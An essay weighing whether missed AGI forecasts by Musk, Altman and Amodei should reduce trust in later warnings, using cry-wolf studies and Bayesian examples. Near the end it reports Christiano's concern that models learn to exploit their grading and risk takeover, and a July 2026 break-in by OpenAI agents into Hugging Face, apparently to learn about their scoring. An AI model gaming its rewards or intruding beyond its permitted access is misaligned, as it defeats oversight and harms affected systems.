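Belief in near-term AGI has pushed American policy in different directions. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei used the same dangers to argue for both speed and restraint. He said that controlling the supply of chips would "give America enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". Bengio, who testified alongside him and shared his sense of urgency, wanted multilateral oversight of research on defences against rogue AI, to reduce the danger of an arms race. The US-China commission later recommended that the United States race to develop AGI.

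These conclusions differ mainly because the speakers fear different things. If AGI is near, an official who mostly fears China will want to build it faster, and one who mostly fears the AI will want to slow down. Buchanan fears both, and thinks the country should gain a lead and then use the time to make itself safer and better prepared. If it wastes that time, he said, "we get zero points". His policy is coherent, but officials can easily pursue the lead without using the time it gives them, since a company or agency can always find a reason to extend the lead.

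The AI Now Institute accuses both the Biden and Trump administrations of using investment, executive power and a refusal to regulate to push American companies ahead in a race to AGI. That describes much of 2025 fairly well, but the institute credits belief in AGI for policies that people also supported for other reasons. Buchanan defends the chip controls on grounds other than AGI. Sacks thought AGI was overhyped and still wanted America to "win the AI race", by which he meant competition between companies, open-source models and useful products.

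Predictions of when AGI will arrive could affect regulation more than data centre construction. Companies will build data centres for ordinary commercial reasons, but few officials would ban superintelligence or review every new model unless they thought something dangerous was close. This may be why the White House ignored years of forecasts but made plans for testing when it learned of the specific danger Mythos already posed.

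Trump continued to support both building AI and some control over it. In early November 2026 he said, "I don't mind guardrails," provided they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, and he also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

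## Whether missed predictions weaken later warnings

Musk, Altman and Amodei have all made predictions that did not come true by the dates they gave. Anyone who knows this should trust their next dates less, and a simple calculation shows roughly how much less.

Suppose a listener gives even odds that a speaker is well informed. A well-informed speaker's dated claims come true 60% of the time, and other people's come true 10% of the time. Before any deadline has passed, the chance that the speaker's next claim is true is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35%. Then three claims in a row fail. A well-informed speaker has a 0.4³ = 6.4% chance of missing three times running, and an uninformed one a 0.9³ = 72.9% chance. The listener should now think:

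P(informed, given three misses) = (0.5 × 0.064) / (0.5 × 0.064 + 0.5 × 0.729) ≈ 8%

P(next claim is true) = 0.08 × 0.6 + 0.92 × 0.1 ≈ 14%

| Misses in a row | Chance that the speaker is well informed | Chance that the next claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 35% |
| 1 | 31% | 25% |
| 2 | 16% | 18% |
| 3 | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 10% |

The first missed prediction reduces trust the most, because there is less trust to lose after it. The estimated chance that a later warning is right never falls below 10%, because even an uninformed speaker is sometimes right.

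The calculation treats each miss as a separate test, which is too harsh if several claims rest on one mistake. Musk may have missed in both 2020 and 2024 because he overestimated the same trend. The calculation also counts a claim that came true a month late as a complete failure, so it would penalise Amodei's forecast about code at Anthropic as heavily as one that was wrong by decades.

Even a 14% chance of harm can justify taking precautions. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) shows this using Aesop's villagers. Each time the boy raises the alarm, six villagers run up the hill and lose an hour's work, worth $10 each. A wolf would kill about three sheep, worth $200 each. Running saves money on average if the chance of a wolf is above 60 / 600, or 10%. At 14%, the villagers would save an average of $84 in sheep for $60 of lost work, so they should have kept running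 after the third false alarm. If the boy cried wolf whenever the chance reached 10%, up to nine in ten of his alarms could be false and the villagers would still be right to respond.

For an AGI claim, the calculation needs two more steps, because AGI might arrive and do no harm, and a precaution might not work. If AGI would cause a particular disaster one time in five, and the precaution would prevent half of such disasters, the 14% falls to 0.14 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.4%. The precaution is then worth taking if it costs less than 1.4% of what the disaster would. For a large disaster, testing models before release could easily cost less than that. Stopping all AI development is much more expensive, so people who agree on the 14% could still disagree about whether to do it.

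### Shocks and salted roads

*Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) describes experiments in which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with electric shocks to study how false alarms changed their fear and what they did to protect themselves. A series of warnings led up to the shock. He reported fairly strong and reliable effects. In one version, people had three minutes to act, but most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began, so Breznitz then varied how long they had to decide. People who act on the first warning have little to go on except their trust in the alarm, whereas someone who hears that AGI will arrive in 2028 can wait to see how the next few models turn out.

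Later experiments measured the effect on decisions that cost money. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 388 people recruited from psychology courses played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was cheaper on average when the chance of freezing was above 20%. Most participants received advice from a computer aid, and the chance of freezing at which it recommended salting varied between groups.

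| Aid advised salt when the chance of freezing reached | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means people made the same decisions as others who never saw the advice. Compliance was about half a standard deviation lower with the aid that most readily recommended action than with the one set at 20%. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that LeClerc and Joslyn knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had found a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, and that the effect they found was moderate.

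Some of that lost compliance was reasonable, because the first decision aid recommended salt on nights when the chance of freezing was only 10%, which wasted money. The last aid gave the fewest false alarms and earned the most trust, but it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights and people stopped following it. Forecasters can therefore lose influence by warning too rarely as well as too often.

All four aids were wrong more than half the time, so the experiment can't show what happens when false alarms are rare. Cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference. Giving people the chance of freezing along with the advice helped much more, raising compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 with the 20% aid. Economists who ran a similar game also found that flat recommendations to take precautions suffered more from the cry-wolf effect than those that came with a probability, because they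 implied false certainty.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers can check whether people in the places with the most false alarms have stopped heeding warnings, though they disagree about the answer.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. This effect is large, about the same size as that of how early the warning came. But they didn't observe whether people ignored warnings, only how many were killed or injured.

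Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of the storm what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Their estimate implies that when the share of false alarms is ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action are about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing about 39% lower.

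These people didn't seem to know how many false alarms their area had had. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of all warnings were false. The actual share of false alarms didn't predict people's ratings after controlling for other factors, and the ratings didn't predict what people did. If false alarms make people less likely to take shelter, they must do so without people keeping count. Alternatively, counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that has the same effect. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result.

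In four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. On average, people guessed that 39% of their warnings were false alarms, while the actual rate in their counties averaged about 87%. The actual rate didn't predict whether people had taken protective action, and those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted.

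For the same ten-point difference in false alarms, the first pair of surveys implies about 6% higher odds of acting, with a plausible range from 3% lower to 15% higher. A fall of 18% is well outside that range, so the disagreement isn't just due to one sample being too small. But the surveys covered different places and times. About 30% of the people Lim and colleagues surveyed lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, which left less contrast between counties. Lim's respondents were also recalling past tornadoes, while Trainor and colleagues asked about a storm in the previous few weeks.

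People's accounts of their own reactions are mixed too. In Lim and colleagues' survey, 58% agreed that a false alarm made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% agreed that it made them more critical of such warnings, and 55% said they would look for more information before acting. Stopping to check can be dangerous when there is little time. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a resident of Carnation, a Washington State town with a faulty evacuation siren, said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The town's mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found that nobody else was coming.

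Trainor and colleagues report that earlier research on hurricanes and floods mostly found no cry-wolf effect. Overall, the evidence suggests that false alarms probably make people somewhat slower to act, but that many still respond to warnings that are usually wrong.

### Expired climate deadlines

Weather warnings expire within hours, whereas forecasts of climate catastrophe, like AGI forecasts, can take decades to expire. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 such climate forecasts, 48 of which had passed their dates by the end of 2020. They point out that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure". If one came true, there might be nobody left to record it, so a perfect record of failure is weak evidence that the danger was never real.

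The same applies to warnings that AI will wipe out humanity, but not to most AGI predictions, because people could still be alive after AGI arrives and see that the forecasters were right.

Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did, which put them at a disadvantage in getting attention. Rode and Fischbeck suspect that the media are biased against uncertainty rather than against science. They also think that climate scientists who try to appear unanimous make the danger seem more serious but can lose credibility. But Rode and Fischbeck measured how widely forecasts spread, so their results don't show whether people who saw a deadline pass then stopped believing the next one.

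### How an AGI date differs from a siren

The road managers learned every morning whether it had frozen. Nobody can check AGI predictions this way, because speakers define AGI differently and several of the best-known predictions came with no test. The deadline Musk set in 2020 passed in July 2025 without any event to remind people of it. Few people are likely to remember what he told a newspaper columnist five years earlier, given that people who had heard the sirens themselves guessed that 39% of warnings were false when the figure was 87%.

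AI also keeps improving between missed predictions. The models of December 2026 are much closer to AGI than those of 2024, whereas three false tornado alarms don't bring a town any closer to having a tornado. Suppose the listener in the first example has lowered the chance that the next claim is true to 14% after three misses, then sees AI prove a famous theorem. If such a proof is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the chance rises to about 33%, almost where it started. A listener could therefore be right to distrust Musk's dates and still expect AGI sooner than before.

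The National Weather Service has nothing to sell when it forecasts a tornado, but some people who predict AGI are raising money. The public seems to care about this difference. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, some described a reasonable warning about a storm that happened to miss, and others described an unjustified warning. One person said of the forecasters, "they lied to us". When an AGI prediction made during fundraising turns out wrong, people have more reason to see it as unjustified than as reasonable.

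Lim and colleagues found that people mostly felt relief and gratitude when a tornado failed to arrive, which may be why they forgave the forecasters. Someone who feared for their job might feel the same way when a predicted AGI date passes, but an investor who had bought shares because of the prediction would not. A missed date could therefore damage trust more among people who took the prediction as a promise than among those who took it as a warning, even if both groups heard it in the same interview.

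### Trust in AI companies and experts

Americans didn't trust AI companies much even before the recent deadlines passed. In surveys from the second half of 2024, published in the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 59% of the public and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In the 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, about half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, and slightly fewer had that much confidence in technology companies.

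Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to forecasts. Bentley University and Gallup found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. This rise came before any of the deadlines in the table of twelve claims had passed, so it would be hard to attribute a later rise or fall to missed dates.

These polls also don't measure whether people believe Altman's predictions. Someone can think he is irresponsible and still believe his dates for AGI, and believing them is a good reason to worry about how responsible he is.

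Surveys of what people expect from AI are a little more relevant. The LEAP panel asked in two rounds how important AI would be by 2040. Three of the twelve claims expired between those rounds, from September to December 2025, and the public's average answer hardly changed. Any cry-wolf effect was too small to show, or the new models of early 2026 offset it.

Only the 2060 date significantly raised job worries in Menon and Zhang's experiment. One possible reason is that people find near dates hard to believe even without a record of missed predictions.

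### Whether short dates discredit safety warnings

Some people who worry about AI fear that predicting that AGI will come soon will make the AI safety movement lose credibility. They argue that if its members tell officials to expect AGI in 2027 and it doesn't come, those officials will ignore them in 2035, when the danger is real. They also complain that the movement accepts weak arguments for early dates, and cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

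The usual reply is that AGI doesn't have to be likely to be worth preparing for. Someone who calls it "unlikely" may still give it a 10% or 20% chance, and few people are working on the problem. That is a good reason to prepare, but a 10% chance doesn't justify every precaution. Critics point out that some proposals, such as air strikes on rogue data centres or a deliberate race with China, could be disastrous if AGI turned out to be far away. Money spent on AI safety also can't be spent on other problems, such as preventing nuclear war.

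The reply also works only for people who gave a probability. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is well calibrated, and that otherwise the forecaster's events happen 20% of the time whatever the stated probability. If the forecaster said 90% and the event doesn't happen by the predicted date, the chance of good calibration falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. If the forecaster said 30%, it falls only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.8), or 47%. Anthropic's letter to the White House said "will be built". If January 2029 passes without powerful AI, the company can't easily say it meant a chance worth preparing for.

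Giving probabilities therefore protects a forecaster's credibility, and LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that it also makes people more likely to act on the advice. But if AI forecasts spread as climate forecasts do, fewer people will hear the ones that mention uncertainty. News reports can also leave the uncertainty out, as newspapers did when they treated *AI 2027*'s most likely year as a firm prediction.

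Forecasters could instead keep quiet until they are nearly sure. Roulston and Smith modeled this option, assuming that people obey warnings less often the more false alarms they get. Under one simple assumption about how quickly people lose patience, the best policy when a precaution is cheap is to warn only once the event is about 58% likely. Britain's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. But when people are very intolerant of false alarms and near-certain forecasts are rare, waiting reduces the expected cost by less than 5%. AGI forecasters are probably in this position, since they may not become nearly sure until it is too late to prepare.

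Failing to warn can also damage credibility. Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger and colleagues, who found that people trusted the National Weather Service less both after false alarms and after tornadoes it had failed to predict. By the same logic, the experts who expected AI to solve its first major open mathematics problem in about 2054 could also lose some credibility.

After GPT-5's launch, the essayist Rohit Krishnan gave an example of how people come to discount warnings. In *The AI vibe shift*, he described alarm giving way to what he called realism. Two years earlier, he recalled, people had feared that even a small improvement in AI could set off runaway self-improvement and mass unemployment. Developers had since trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the supposed threshold of danger, and the feared harms had not arrived. He compared these fears to the mathematician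 John von Neumann's 1955 warning that by 1980 the world would be dangerously small for the weapons people could make, and concluded that advanced technology doesn't inevitably bring catastrophe.

That conclusion is true, but few of the people he was answering had said that catastrophe was inevitable. Biden's order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government. That threshold wasn't a forecast of disaster, so passing it safely didn't prove anyone wrong. Von Neumann warned of a danger, and the world may have avoided nuclear war partly by luck. Krishnan was right when he wrote that there had been no dramatic hacks by powerful models, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

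Such discounting may last only until people can check a danger for themselves. At the White House, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI in August 2025, but officials still planned reviews of new models once Claude Mythos Preview presented a danger they could check. Some people in the safety movement expect the public to change its mind just as quickly, as it did about covid in early 2020. If they are right, a few missed dates won't matter much. But this depends on the danger becoming clear in time, and warnings need trust most when nobody can yet demonstrate the danger.

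### Paul Christiano and the executives' record

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He fears that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). At the same event Geoffrey Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

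The record gives little reason to group Christiano's warning with Musk's and Altman's, though listeners might do so because it also has a date. His best-known forecast to have been settled, on the Mathematical Olympiad, was too cautious. His argument also rests on how companies train their models, which other researchers can examine. They have found some support for it. For example, OpenAI's agents apparently carried out the July break-in to learn about their scoring.

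A reasonable listener should count the executives' missed predictions against Christiano only to the extent that he shares their evidence, methods or motives. In the first example, suppose there is a one-in-four chance that Christiano is exactly as well informed as an executive who has missed three times, and that otherwise the listener gives him even odds of being well informed. The chance that he is well informed is then 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 50%, or about 40%, and the chance that his claim is true falls from 35% to about 30%. If the listener is instead certain that he is exactly as well informed as the executive, the chance that his claim is true falls to 14%.

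Real listeners may be closer to the second case. Christiano used to work at OpenAI, and executives signed the best-known statement on extinction risk alongside independent scientists. To outsiders, these people can look like one group that has been predicting the same thing for years. Hinton also made a wrong prediction about radiologists that is often mocked.

However, people may judge a forecast mainly by whether they already like its source. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were less common, regardless of the actual rate. Someone who trusts university scientists may forgive Hinton's missed prediction about radiologists. Someone who dislikes technology companies may blame Altman for every missed date, even those he didn't predict.

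Christiano's warning will be hard to score. "High risk" isn't a number, and if no takeover has happened by November 2029, he can fairly say that the world was lucky or that people took precautions. It would be more useful to check sooner whether the behaviour he describes is getting worse, because that could show his reasoning is wrong before 2029.

### What researchers could still measure

Nobody appears to have measured whether the public knows that any AGI date has passed. This matters because people can't discount a speaker for misses they have never heard of. It also appears that nobody has followed the same people from before a deadline until after it, or asked whether an executive's missed date makes them trust an independent researcher less.

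Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 offers a good opportunity to test how a missed prediction affects public opinion. A polling company could ask a few thousand people when they expect such AI, whom they trust on the subject and whether they support testing models before release. It would need to do this before the end of March. If the deadline passes without such AI, the company could question the same people again in the summer, after reminding a randomly chosen half of them what Anthropic had predicted. A difference between the two halves' answers would show how the miss affects people who know about it. Asking the other half whether they remember the prediction would show how many people know about it without a reminder.
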